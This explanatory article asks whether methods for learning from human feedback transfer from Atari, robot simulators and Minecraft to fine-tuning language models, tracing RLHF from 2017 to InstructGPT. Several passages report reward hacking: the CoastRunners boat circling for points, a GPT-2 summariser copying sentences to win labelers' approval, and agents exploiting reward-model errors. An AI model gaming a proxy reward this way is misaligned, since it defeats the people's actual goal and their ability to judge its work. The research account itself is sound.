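# Do Methods for Learning from Human Feedback Carry Over from Games and Simulations to Foundation Models?

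## Fuzzy goals and how machines learn them from people

Learning from human feedback is a family of methods for training a machine to do what people want when nobody can write that down as a score. Researchers built most of the modern versions in video games and physics simulators, where an agent acts step by step and a crash does no harm. AI companies now use them on foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data. Further training, called fine-tuning, turns these models into products such as assistants that answer questions. The methods are much the same in both settings, but nearly everything else differs, so it is unclear how much of what people learned from games holds for language models.

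In one task from the block-building video game Minecraft, the player starts among steep hills with two buckets of water and a snowball, and must make a waterfall and then take a scenic picture of it. Throwing the snowball counts as taking the picture. Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021), in *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, set this task for a contest in which human judges considered whether there was a waterfall and how good the picture was. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, set a language task, which was to write a good summary of a post from the forum Reddit in fewer than 48 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). They counted a summary as good if it faithfully conveyed the post to somebody who would read only the summary.

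Most people can look at two such pictures or summaries and tell which is better, but it is hard to write a program that does the same. A fuzzy goal is one that people can judge but for which nobody can write an adequate automatic score. Winning at Go and getting a program to pass its tests are not fuzzy goals, because a few lines of code can check whether they have been achieved.

### Why a hand-written score fails

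A programmer who tries to write a reward for the waterfall task anyway might count the blocks of flowing water in the picture. An agent can maximise that count by flooding the hillside and photographing the water, since two buckets of water are enough to create an endless supply in Minecraft. She can add terms for sky, distance and framing, but the agent can exploit those too, and none of them measures whether the picture is scenic.

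Summarization already had a hand-written score, ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with one written by a person. ROUGE can give a high score to a summary that uses the right words but reverses who left whom. Stiennon and colleagues found that ROUGE agreed with human choices between pairs of summaries about 57% of the time when the summaries came from models that had only imitated human ones. Agreement fell to about 50%, the level of chance, on summaries from the better model they had trained. ROUGE therefore no longer tracked human preferences at the point where someone might have wanted to use it to improve the model further.

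The standard example of a score that fails to capture the intended goal comes from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent the company trained to play it. Most players take the aim to be finishing the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each pass to when they reappeared. It scored on average 20 percent higher than human players, despite catching fire, hitting other boats and going the wrong way.

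DeepMind (2020) analyses the CoastRunners targets as a shaping reward, which is given on the way to a goal to make the goal easier to learn. Shaping is safe from looping if the bonus for each step is the change in some measure of progress Φ, or Φ(after) − Φ(before). Leaving discounting aside, the bonuses then add up to zero over any loop that ends where it began, as Roitman (2026) explains in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*. The CoastRunners targets instead gave new reward on every lap. Somebody could write down a suitable Φ for a boat race, perhaps starting with distance along the course. For the scenic picture, Φ would have to measure how close a half-built waterfall is to being scenic, and the original problem was that nobody could write such a score.

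Shah and colleagues argue that the problem is that training treats the score as the complete definition of good behaviour in every possible situation, including ones the programmer never thought of. They would rather treat it as one piece of evidence about what she wants, which may be flawed, and consider it alongside other evidence.

### Policies, trajectories and rewards

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward, which is a number. The policy is the rule that chooses the action. Here it is always a neural network, and it gives probabilities: in this state, perhaps 70% for walking forward and 5% for jumping. A trajectory is a record of what the agent saw and did over a stretch of time. Training adjusts the policy to raise the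 expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for a little over a third of its face value. The learning itself comes down to something simple, as Sun (2023) puts it in *Reinforcement Learning in the Era of LLMs*: make the actions that led to high total reward more probable, and the others less.

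A Minecraft trajectory records the video frame, keys and mouse movements 20 times a second, so a minute of play is 1,200 steps. Writing text fits the same scheme, with the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. The environment only appends that token, so, as Sun stresses, the current state and action fully determine the next state. However, there are many actions to choose from, as a typical vocabulary has 32,000 to 128,000 tokens according to Roitman.

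Many researchers simplify further and treat the entire response as one action that earns one reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes this version by its usual name, a bandit problem. The name comes from the slot machine, where each pull of the lever is a separate gamble.

### What counts as feedback

Ordinary reinforcement learning takes the reward as given. When the goal is fuzzy, the reward has to come from people, who can supply evidence in different forms. Shah and colleagues use "feedback" broadly to mean any information about what the designer intends. A person can demonstrate the task, compare two attempts, rate a single attempt with a number, or correct one, for instance by editing a summary until it is right. Even the state of a room is evidence. If a vase stands unbroken in a busy hallway, the people who live there have presumably been walking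 around it.

Demonstrations provide a lot of information per minute, and training a policy to predict what the demonstrators did (behavioural cloning) needs no reward. But someone has to be able to do the task. Hardly anyone could control the joints of a simulated one-legged robot well enough to demonstrate a backflip, though anyone can recognise one. The problem with ratings is that one person's seven is another's five. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, especially when judging simulated robots. They used comparisons in their method, and later language-model work did the same.

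### RLHF, step by step

Reinforcement learning may need a reward for each of many millions of steps, more than anyone could watch. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains a second network, the reward model, to predict people's judgments and stand in for them most of the time. Christiano and colleagues needed human feedback on less than 1% of their agents' interactions with the environment.

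The process starts with some policy, however bad. Christiano and colleagues used a randomly initialised network. Stiennon and colleagues used a language model pretrained on a large body of text and then trained to imitate human-written summaries. Work in games can also start from a pretrained model. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) reviews a contest in which entrants could begin with one that was already able to move around in Minecraft.

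The policy then produces examples of behaviour, which people compare in pairs. In the Atari and robot experiments, a person watched two clips of one to two seconds each and answered "left", "right", "tie" or "can't tell", usually within three to five seconds. In the summary experiments, a labeler read the post and two candidate summaries, then rated on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one was better than the other.

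These answers train the reward model. In Atari it was a small network that looked at four frames of the game. For summaries it was a copy of the summarising model with an extra output that yields a single number. Either way, something has to connect the numbers to the choices people made, and that link is a formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

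Here r_A and r_B are the rewards that the model assigns to the two attempts. If they are 2.0 and 0.5, the difference is 1.5. Since exp(−1.5) is about 0.22 and 1/1.22 is about 0.82, the model predicts that a person will choose A about 82% of the time. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings is used to estimate who will win.

Training adjusts the reward model to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. If the person picks A in the example, the penalty is 0.20. If she picks B, it is 1.70, and the next update pushes the two rewards closer together.

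The formula depends only on the gap between the two rewards. Rewards of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same 82%, so the zero point is arbitrary and researchers choose it by convention. Stiennon and colleagues set the average reward of the human-written summaries to zero. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for human error by assuming that one answer in ten is random. This lowers the 82% to about 79% and keeps the prediction from reaching certainty, however large the gap.

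For a game clip, r_A is the sum of the rewards the model predicts at each step, while for a summary it is one number for the whole text.

Next comes reinforcement learning proper, with the reward model's output as the reward. For language models, a further term usually goes in:

R = r − b · log(p / p_ref)

In this formula p is the probability that the policy now gives to the response, and p_ref is the probability under a reference model, normally the policy from which training began. The coefficient b sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a response earns r = 2.0 from the reward model, b is 0.1 and the log ratio is 5, which means that the policy has become about 148 times as likely to write this response as the reference model was. The penalty is 0.5 and the response nets 1.5. A duller response with r = 1.7 that has not become any more likely keeps all of its 1.7 and comes out ahead.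 (Stiennon and colleagues used b = 0.05 in their main runs, which would leave the more distant response with 1.75, just in front.)

The log ratio, averaged over the policy's own responses, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. This is why the penalty is called the KL penalty. Stiennon and colleagues say it discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and keeps the responses similar to those the reward model was trained on. Christiano and colleagues' experiments had no penalty for leaving the starting policy and instead used an entropy bonus, a small addition to the reward for keeping the choice of actions varied.

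Then the loop repeats. Because the policy has changed, it produces behaviour that the reward model has not seen, and people compare some of that too. Christiano and colleagues ran these steps at the same time, collecting new comparisons while the agent played. Stiennon and colleagues worked in large batches, sending out comparisons and then retraining on all the data so far.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still teaches this method, Bradley–Terry reward modelling followed by KL-penalised reinforcement learning, as the standard pipeline, but it is no longer the only way to apply reinforcement learning to a language model. Roitman presents it alongside a newer approach that uses verifiable rewards. These rewards come from an automatic check that fuzzy goals by definition lack, such as whether an answer matches the known one or code passes its tests.

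### The two settings side by side

The table uses one well-documented experiment for each setting.

| | Christiano and colleagues: Atari games and simulated robots | Stiennon and colleagues: summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | Random network | Pretrained language model, fine-tuned on human summaries |
| Actions | Game controls or joint movements | The next token, from a vocabulary of many thousands |
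| Length of episode | Effectively one continuous run in Atari; people judge clips of about 25 steps | Fewer than 48 tokens |
| Where reward arrives | At every step | Once, at the end of the summary |
| Who judges | Contractors with a short task description, sometimes the researchers | Hired labelers whom the researchers trained and monitored |
| Cost of a trial | About 2 milliseconds of computing per game step; 3 to 5 seconds of a person's time per comparison | About 28 GPU-seconds per summary; minutes of a person's time per comparison |

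An Atari run of 50 million steps took about a day on a machine with one graphics processor (GPU) and cost about $25, compared with about $36 for the five hours of human labour. Fine-tuning the larger summariser took about 320 GPU-days for a million summaries. These computing figures come from rough division and include the time spent updating the networks. The hardware also differs, so only the orders of magnitude are meaningful. Stiennon and colleagues report thousands of hours of labelling for a training set of roughly 65,000 comparisons.

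Some cells in the table would be different for other experiments. A Minecraft task runs far longer than a two-second clip, and people have to watch it. Shah and colleagues budgeted about $100 for the human evaluation of each contest entry. The language column is more typical of its field. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists a learned reward model and a single reward for the whole response among the usual features of RLHF for language models. It also lists the absence of discounting, which the table leaves out. Stiennon and colleagues set the discount factor γ to 1, while Christiano and colleagues used 0.99 for Atari and 0.995 for the robots.

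## What it means for a method to carry over, and why one might expect it

A method for learning from human feedback is a recipe. It takes a starting policy, a task and a budget of people's time, and it produces a trained policy. Let Q stand for how good that policy is when people judge it, as opposed to how highly the reward model scores it. A method M carries over from a simulated environment to fine-tuning if

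Q_sim(M) > Q_sim(B) and Q_ft(M) > Q_ft(B′)

where B and B′ are the alternatives to M in the two settings. Two people can agree on every result and still disagree about whether M carried over, because one of them compares it with doing nothing and the other with the best rival method.

The definition also depends on when two recipes count as the same method. If M is RLHF in general, then Christiano and colleagues and Stiennon and colleagues used the same method, even though their reward models were different networks and only the second team used a KL penalty. If M includes every setting and line of code, hardly anything carries over. A fair test fixes the description of M before anyone tries it in the new setting. If that description leaves out a KL penalty and fine-tuning works only with one, the method that worked is M plus the penalty.

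### Algorithms, findings, failures and know-how

Algorithms, empirical findings, failure modes, and practical know-how about collecting feedback can each carry over without the others. For example, fitting a Bradley–Terry reward model to comparisons is an algorithm that may help in both settings even if no measurement from Atari holds for text.

The general pattern of a finding can carry over to a new setting even if its exact numbers do not. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) describes language models of up to 1 billion parameters that learned chess in the same stages as a commercial model: pretraining on human data, imitation of worked reasoning, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The paper presents its general patterns, such as how pretraining shapes what reinforcement learning can later achieve, as properties of that pipeline and not of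 chess. It does not claim this for its scaling exponents. Chess needs a vocabulary of only 81 tokens, a program can check every answer exactly, and the reasoning does not depend on knowledge of the world.

A failure mode carries over when the same cause does the same kind of damage in both settings, even if the remedy doesn't carry over. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define reward hacking in a way that makes this checkable. A proxy reward is one that correlates with the true reward across the behaviour of some ordinary base policy. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under the base policy. In their traffic simulator, a few autonomous cars drive among human drivers, the proxy is average speed, and the true reward is the negative of total commuting time. When everyone drives normally, faster traffic means shorter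 commutes. Once a policy optimises for speed, the correlation breaks down and commutes get worse than under normal driving. Laidlaw and colleagues find that the same definition fits simulators of pandemic policy and blood-glucose control, and also a language model trained with RLHF.

Know-how here means knowing how to work with the people who give feedback. Ajeya Cotra lists some of it in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*: which judges to choose, how much training and practice to give them, exactly what to ask, and how to combine their answers and check their quality. Some of this is tied to one setting. The one-to-two-second clips that worked for Atari have no obvious counterpart in summaries, but judges can still be asked to compare summaries instead of scoring them.

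Transferring a trained skill differs from transferring a method, because the trained network itself moves to a new task. In *Play to Generalize*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language model on the game Snake and a puzzle about rotated objects, and its average on three mathematics benchmarks rose from 47.7% to 50.6%. Training with random labels for the Snake moves gave almost no gain, so the content of the game mattered. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) had models play noughts and crosses, a simple poker and a negotiation game against themselves. One pretrained model rose from 34.0% to 44.5% on eight reasoning benchmarks, but two models that had already been through further training gained only 2.0 and 1.4 points. In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 100 text-based games and raised its score on Reasoning Gym, a collection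 of reasoning problems, from 56.04% to 63.48%. The same training on mathematics problems reached 62.29%. Their results on competition mathematics and software repair were inconclusive, and *Stratagem* (2026) warns that patterns learned in a game can stay tied to that game. In the first three of these experiments the reward came from an automatic rule, not human judgment, so even perfect skill transfer from games like these would not show whether a method for learning fuzzy goals carries over.

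### Three tests of rising strength

The weakest test is whether the method runs in the new setting. Passing it shows only that the method doesn't rely on anything the new setting lacks, such as a reward at every step.

A stronger test is whether the method improves on the policy as it was before training. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) started from a 7-billion-parameter language model that had learned to follow instructions by imitation. They measured its win rate, the share of its responses that judges preferred to those of OpenAI's Davinci003 model. Reinforcement learning on a reward model, using the proximal policy optimisation (PPO) algorithm, raised the win rate from 44% to 55%.

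The most demanding test is whether the method beats what practitioners would otherwise use, for the same money and labour. Dubois and colleagues found that PPO performed best of the training methods they tried. Several of the others had succeeded on simpler tasks, and a researcher who had seen only those tasks would have had little warning that these methods would fall short of PPO here.

These tests are hard to apply to a method that practitioners adopt and later replace with a simpler one. PPO is an example, since much language-model work has moved on to simpler algorithms. One of these, *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without reinforcement learning. PPO still passes the first two tests, because a later invention doesn't change an improvement that people already measured. It may have passed the third test in one year and failed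 it in another, so a verdict on that test needs to include a date. It also needs to include which part of the method it covers, because *Direct Preference Optimization* drops only the reinforcement learning and keeps the comparisons and the Bradley–Terry formula.

When practitioners replace a method with a simpler one, their choice alone doesn't show whether simulators are a good guide to fine-tuning. The simpler method might have won in the simulator too if anyone had thought of it, in which case the simulator was a good guide. If the simpler method wins only in fine-tuning, the two settings rank the methods differently and the simulator would have misled people. Finding out which is true requires running both methods in both settings.

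### Ranking the same methods in both settings

Suppose someone did this with four methods. The scores below are invented and represent human-judged win rates against a fixed opponent.

| Method | Simulator score (invented) | Rank | Fine-tuning score (invented) | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72% | 1 | 61% | 2 |
| B | 65% | 2 | 64% | 1 |
| C | 58% | 3 | 50% | 4 |
| D | 51% | 4 | 53% | 3 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse:

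ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of methods and d is the difference between a method's two ranks. Each d is 1 or −1, so the squares add up to 4, and ρ = 1 − 24/60 = 0.6.

Whether 0.6 is good enough depends on what the simulator is used for. A team that fine-tuned with only the simulator's top method would choose A and score three points lower than with B. If it tried the top two instead, it would find the best method without testing C and D.

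However, a correlation of 0.6 across four methods is weak evidence that the rankings are related. Of the 24 ways to order four methods, 5 give a correlation of 0.6 or more, so unrelated rankings would reach 0.6 about 21% of the time. With eleven methods, they would reach it about 3% of the time. The scores are also noisy. Dubois and colleagues evaluated on 805 instructions, which gives a win rate near 60% a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the gap between A and B could easily be due to chance.

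A real study would therefore need many methods, several training runs of each, and fuzzy tasks in both settings, with people judging the final results. Each method would have to get the same hours of feedback and the same tuning effort. Tuning can easily make the comparison unfair by accident. In its robot experiments, *Adaptive Preference Scaling for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) chose hyperparameters in two ways. One was to keep whichever policy earned the highest return in the simulator. A fuzzy goal has no such return, so a method that needs it to choose good hyperparameters will look better in the simulator than it deserves. The other was to keep the reward model that best predicted preferences, which can be done in both settings.

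A limited search turned up no study that ranks several feedback methods both in games or simulators and in fine-tuning foundation models. Three works come close in different ways.

*AlpacaFarm* has the right design for testing whether methods carry over, but it includes no games. Dubois and colleagues compared eleven methods using two kinds of judge: people, and commercial language models prompted to imitate people at about $6 per thousand judgments. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.98, or 0.94 without some existing models that the team had not trained, for which only the final judging differed. So a ranking of methods can carry over from imitation judges to real ones, though the imitation had to match people in more than how often it agreed with them. A single GPT-4 prompt agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other (65% against 66%), yet it showed a different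 pattern of over-optimisation. To reproduce what happened with people, the team had to use 13 varied simulated judges and flip a quarter of their answers at random.

Laidlaw and colleagues did cover both settings, but they compared penalties for departing from a base policy, not whole feedback methods. They applied two measures of divergence, KL and chi-squared, either to the policy's choice of actions or to its occupancy measure, which is how often the policy gets into each situation and takes each action there. They report that the chi-squared penalty on occupancy prevented reward hacking better than the usual kind of penalty in four realistic settings, one of them RLHF. This is some evidence that a remedy for reward hacking carries over. But if a whole response is treated as a single action, the policy has no influence over which prompts it receives, so penalizing occupancy is identical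 to penalizing actions, and fine-tuning can't test the difference between them.

*Adaptive Preference Scaling for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* uses the more common design, testing one new way of training a reward model against a baseline on three simulated robots and on language generation. With two methods, a rank correlation can only be 1 or −1, and researchers have less reason to publish a new method that does worse than the baseline.

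### The argument for expecting transfer

With so little direct evidence, people's expectations rest mostly on argument. The case for transfer has three premises.

1. Both settings pose the same formal problem. Writing text fits the general scheme of states, actions and rewards, so an algorithm written for that scheme can run on it. The trouble is that almost anything fits this form, including heating a house.

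2. Good methods use only that form. A method that contains nothing about boats or robot joints loses nothing when they disappear. But two problems can share a form and differ in size, and size can decide which method is better. In a standard result that Sun cites, the worst-case number of mistakes from behavioural cloning grows with the square of the number of steps, while for a learner whom an expert corrects along the way it grows only in proportion. The gap can reach a factor of about 48 for a short summary and 1,200 for a minute of Minecraft.

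3. Trials in simulators are cheap, so researchers can try many ideas and keep the best. Cheap trials can also teach the wrong lesson, because a game may give away the goal. Shah and colleagues point out that agents driven only by curiosity tend to score well on Atari, where playing badly often ends the game, and that a simulated hopping robot reached about a third of expert performance on a reward that never changed.

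If all three premises hold, researchers should expect a method that does well in simulators to do well in fine-tuning, and they should look for new methods in simulators first. The first two premises support the expectation, and the third only makes it worth acting on. Shah and colleagues had a similar idea when they planned the Minecraft contest. They wanted algorithms that would transfer to real-world settings, so they scored entrants on four tasks to discourage solutions that fitted only one. This was a sensible way to aim for the second premise, but it doesn't show that the premise is true.

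### The argument against

The case against transfer is that methods depend on more than the form of the problem.

1. The starting policy matters, and it differs. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), as in the summary experiments, the policy starts from a pretrained language model, so the KL penalty ties it to behaviour that is already competent. A random Atari network has no behaviour worth staying close to. But nothing forces researchers to start from random networks in a simulator, and some Minecraft entrants began with a pretrained agent.

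2. The length of the task matters, and it differs. This was a clear contrast when language models wrote 48-token summaries. It is much less clear now that they act over many steps: the standard *GlyphBench* games allow up to 512 turns, and one small model took 73 on average before any training on them.

3. The data matter, and they differ. A simulator can generate a new situation whenever one is needed, whereas Dubois and colleagues had to set aside 10,000 instructions for comparisons and another 20,000 for methods such as PPO. Still, researchers choose how much feedback to collect and of what kind, so they could match the two settings if they wanted to.

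4. The overseer's competence matters, and it differs. Anyone can see whether there is a waterfall, but a person comparing two answers about tax law may miss the error that matters, which is one reason why Cotra prefers work on large models to work on games. In reply, a researcher can handicap the judge in a game by hiding part of the screen, and plenty of fine-tuning concerns things that people judge well, such as tone.

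5. These differences change which methods work, and don't just raise or lower all the scores together. The objection is that this would prove too much. The same four things vary from one language task to another and from one generation of models to the next, and practitioners reuse methods across those gaps all the time.

The disagreement is mostly about the last premise. If starting from a pretrained model added 20 points to every method's score, the simulator's scores would all be wrong, but its ranking of the methods would still hold. The ranking changes only if pretraining helps some methods more than others, and there are reasons to think it sometimes does. A method whose main strength is exploring from scratch gains little from a policy that is already competent, while a KL penalty is useful only when there is a competent policy to stay near. *AlpacaFarm* shows that one of the four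 factors, the judge, can change without changing the ranking much, but it provides no evidence about the other three.

The arguments also apply more strongly to some results than to others. Reward hacking requires only an imperfect proxy and a policy strong enough to exploit it. Both settings have these, so reward hacking should carry over even where the best algorithm does not. The number of comparisons a task requires depends on the starting policy, the task's length, the data and the judges, so there is little reason to expect a figure from Atari to hold for a language model.

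## Reward learning from comparisons, from Atari to language models

RLHF is the clearest case of a method that worked first in simulated environments and then on foundation models. Five papers cover this move, from Atari games in 2017 to a forerunner of ChatGPT in 2022. Before 2017, researchers had already learned rewards from people's rankings, but in small problems with features that programmers chose by hand. Christiano and colleagues wanted to know whether this would still work with deep neural networks, on robots with dozens of moving parts and on games that the agent sees only as images.

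### Atari games and simulated robots, 2017

The tasks were eight standard robot problems and seven Atari games. Each comes with a reward, which the researchers hid from the agent. These environments normally restart when the robot falls over or the player dies, and an agent can learn something about the goal from those restarts, so the researchers hid those signals too. To run many experiments cheaply, they also built an artificial judge that always chose the clip with more of the hidden reward.

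On the robots, 700 comparisons were enough for agents to perform nearly as well as those trained on the real reward. With 1,400 comparisons from the artificial judge, they did slightly better than those agents, perhaps because the learned reward gave credit for behaviour that usually leads to success later. Comparisons from real people were between half as efficient and fully as efficient as the artificial judge's, depending on the task. Human feedback produced better results on Ant, a four-legged robot, because the researchers had asked people to prefer clips in which it was standing upright, which was a useful hint.

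Atari was harder, even with 5,500 human comparisons per game. In Pong and BeamRider, 3,300 comparisons from the artificial judge brought agents close to ordinary reinforcement learning, but in Breakout and Space Invaders they never matched it. With human feedback, the Q\*bert agent failed to get past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro, the agent trained on human feedback did better than the one trained on the real reward. An agent that explores at random rarely overtakes another car, and the labelers rewarded any progress towards overtaking. All the results with real people come from single runs, and one of the researchers did the labeling for two of the robot tasks.

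Christiano and colleagues also taught agents behaviours that had no score. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. Another robot learned to run on one leg from 800, and an Enduro agent learned to stay level with other cars from about 1,300. Of the paper's experiments, these are the most like later work on language, because their goals were fuzzy. They are also the least rigorous, because the researchers gave the feedback themselves and the evidence is a set of videos.

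The team then removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. Comparisons worked much better than numerical scores on the robot tasks, while in Atari neither was consistently better. Collecting all the labels at the beginning worked badly. One Pong agent trained this way learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and it played the same rally over and over. The researchers concluded that people have to keep giving feedback while the agent learns.

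### Adding demonstrations, 2018

An agent that starts by acting at random rarely does anything worth comparing, and a person who only answers "left" or "right" conveys at most a few hundred bits of information per hour. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) tried to fix both problems by starting from recordings of an expert player. The agent first learned to imitate the expert. An annotator then compared clips of the agent's play, and the team trained a reward model on these comparisons as before. In some runs, the team also created labels without an annotator by pairing clips of the expert with clips of the agent's early play and marking the expert's as better.

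The experiments used nine Atari games, including three chosen because random exploration makes almost no progress in them. The full budget was 6,800 comparisons, and other runs used a half, a quarter or a sixth of that. Combining comparisons with demonstrations beat pure imitation in seven or eight of the nine games (the paper gives both counts). In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, comparisons alone produced no progress. Adding demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play, and a fifth of the demonstrations, usually a single playthrough, already helped a lot. They hurt performance in Enduro, where the expert was not very good.

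An artificial judge supplied most of the comparisons, so these results are only partly about human feedback. When contractors judged instead, the agents did clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. The contractors tended to prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. Similar preferences had helped in Enduro a year earlier, but here they produced rewards that trapped the agent in repetitive behaviour. Ibarz and colleagues also saw agents exploit errors in the reward model, but this persisted only when the team had stopped updating the model.

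### GPT-2 and the summariser that copied, 2019

The step to language came in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, which used the 774-million-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-2. There were four tasks: continue a passage from a book in a happy way, continue one in a vividly descriptive way, summarise a news article, and summarise a Reddit post. Labelers picked the best of four texts, so that they had to read each prompt only once. This needs a small extension of the Bradley–Terry formula:

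P(choose i) = exp(r_i) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂) + exp(r₃) + exp(r₄))

If one text has a reward of 2.0 and the other three each have 0.5, the model predicts that a person will choose the first about 60% of the time. With only one other text, also at 0.5, the predicted share would be 82%.

On the style tasks, people preferred the model trained on 5,000 choices to the original 88% of the time for happy text and 86% for descriptive text. They also preferred it 77% of the time to a model trained to score well on an automatic classifier of positive and negative product reviews. Training on 20,000 choices gave no clear improvement.

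Summarization, with 60,000 labels, went wrong. Labelers preferred the model's Reddit summaries to the human-written ones 96% of the time, which worried the researchers. They looked closer and found that the model was copying whole sentences, 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news. A program that just copied the first three sentences did slightly better than the model.

Copying made the summaries accurate. The researchers judged 26 of 30 Reddit summaries to contain only claims that the post supported, compared with 6 of 30 from the original model. They had told labelers to penalise inaccuracy but had not told them to penalise copying, and a labeler who mainly checks whether a sentence appears in the source can work quickly. When choosing the best of four texts, the researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time but with the labelers only 38% to 46% of the time, where guessing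 would give 25%. The policy had learned to write summaries that the labelers preferred, and their idea of a good summary differed from the researchers'.

The team blamed this mostly on labelling continuously during training, as in Atari. By the time they detected a careless worker, some of that person's answers might already have gone into the reward model. A software bug also reversed the sign of the reward while still keeping the policy close to natural language. Because the instructions told labellers to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, the reversed reward taught the model to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep at the time and noticed the problem only when they woke up.

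### Better summaries and then instructions, 2020 to 2022

Stiennon and colleagues made the labeling slower and more careful. They worked in batches, answered labelers' questions in a shared chat room, and gave them regular feedback. Labelers then agreed with researchers 77% of the time on which of two summaries was better, about as often as researchers agreed with each other (73%).

They trained models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. People preferred the smaller model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size that had only learned to imitate human summaries. After the team adjusted for length, people still preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time. That model also summarised news articles almost as well as a model of the same size trained on news summaries, although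 they had trained it only on Reddit posts.

These results show an improvement over the starting policy, but they do not show that the method beats the best alternative for the same money. The team says it could not afford to collect an equally expensive set of high-quality human demonstrations, which might have improved the results of imitation.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, moved from one task to the varied prompts that OpenAI's customers submitted. They trained InstructGPT, a set of GPT-3 models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. About 40 contractors wrote example responses for the models to imitate, covering roughly 13,000 training prompts, some of which the contractors also wrote. For each of another 33,000 prompts, labelers ranked between four and nine responses. A ranking of K responses contains K(K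 − 1)/2 comparisons, so ranking four gives 6 and ranking nine gives 36. Comparisons from the same ranking are closely related, and the reward model overfitted when the team shuffled the comparisons from all the rankings together. The team fixed this by processing all the comparisons for a prompt at once.

Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT to the original GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a prompt with examples to help it follow instructions. They even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. For reward learning, the more relevant comparison is with a 175-billion-parameter model trained only to imitate the labelers. They preferred the largest InstructGPT to that model about 73% of the time, though InstructGPT had also benefited from the extra labelling. Labelers who had supplied no training data had similar preferences.

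The training also made the models worse at some things, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues responded by mixing in some of the original pretraining, so that the policy maximised

(reward − KL penalty) + γ · log p(pretraining text)

where γ is now a weight on the extra term, not a discount factor. This reduced the losses on every test that had got worse and pushed one score above GPT-3's, but the model remained behind on translation and two reading tests. A stronger KL penalty was no substitute, because it lowered the reward a lot and never fully restored the lost skills.

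### What stayed the same and what changed

| | Starting policy | What people judged | Human or artificial labels | Reinforcement learning algorithm | When labelling happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Random network | Pairs of clips | 700 for robots, 5,500 for Atari (human runs) | TRPO, A2C | Throughout training |
| Ibarz and colleagues | Imitation of an expert | Pairs of clips | Up to 6,800, mostly artificial | Deep Q-learning | Throughout training |
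| *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* | GPT-2 | Best of four texts | 5,000 for style, 60,000 for summaries | PPO | Before training for style, throughout for summaries |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Language model trained on human summaries | Pairs of summaries | About 65,000 | PPO | In batches |
| Ouyang and colleagues | GPT-3 trained on demonstrations | Rankings of four to nine responses | Rankings for 33,000 prompts | PPO | Mostly before reinforcement learning |

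All five teams used some form of comparison. The GPT-2 researchers first tried ratings from 1 to 10, but they had the same trouble as before, and the scores also drifted as the model changed. The Bradley–Terry formula carried over with one change, an extension to four options. Ibarz and colleagues got no significant benefit from letting the policy and the reward model share part of a network. The GPT-2 team tried this several times and also failed, because it had far fewer labels for the reward model (at most 60,000) than practice texts for the policy (2 million).

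Neither Atari paper used the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO, though it is often described as part of the original method. Christiano's team used two related algorithms, A2C and TRPO, which also adjust the policy's probabilities directly. They preferred this family because it works well with a reward that keeps changing. That reason mostly stopped applying once teams froze the reward model while training the policy. PPO was developed in work on simulated robots and Atari, but for ordinary rewards rather than learned ones. Deep Q-learning, which estimates the future value of each action, also worked with learned rewards, so the method's success probably didn't depend on the choice of algorithm.

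With language models, people compare whole responses instead of clips. Two Atari clips usually start from different situations, so a person may prefer one because the agent had better luck before the clip began. Two summaries of the same post have the same starting point, which makes the comparison fairer. But the policy gets only one number for the whole text, which doesn't show how much each word contributed. Learning this is manageable with 48 tokens but gets harder as the text gets longer.

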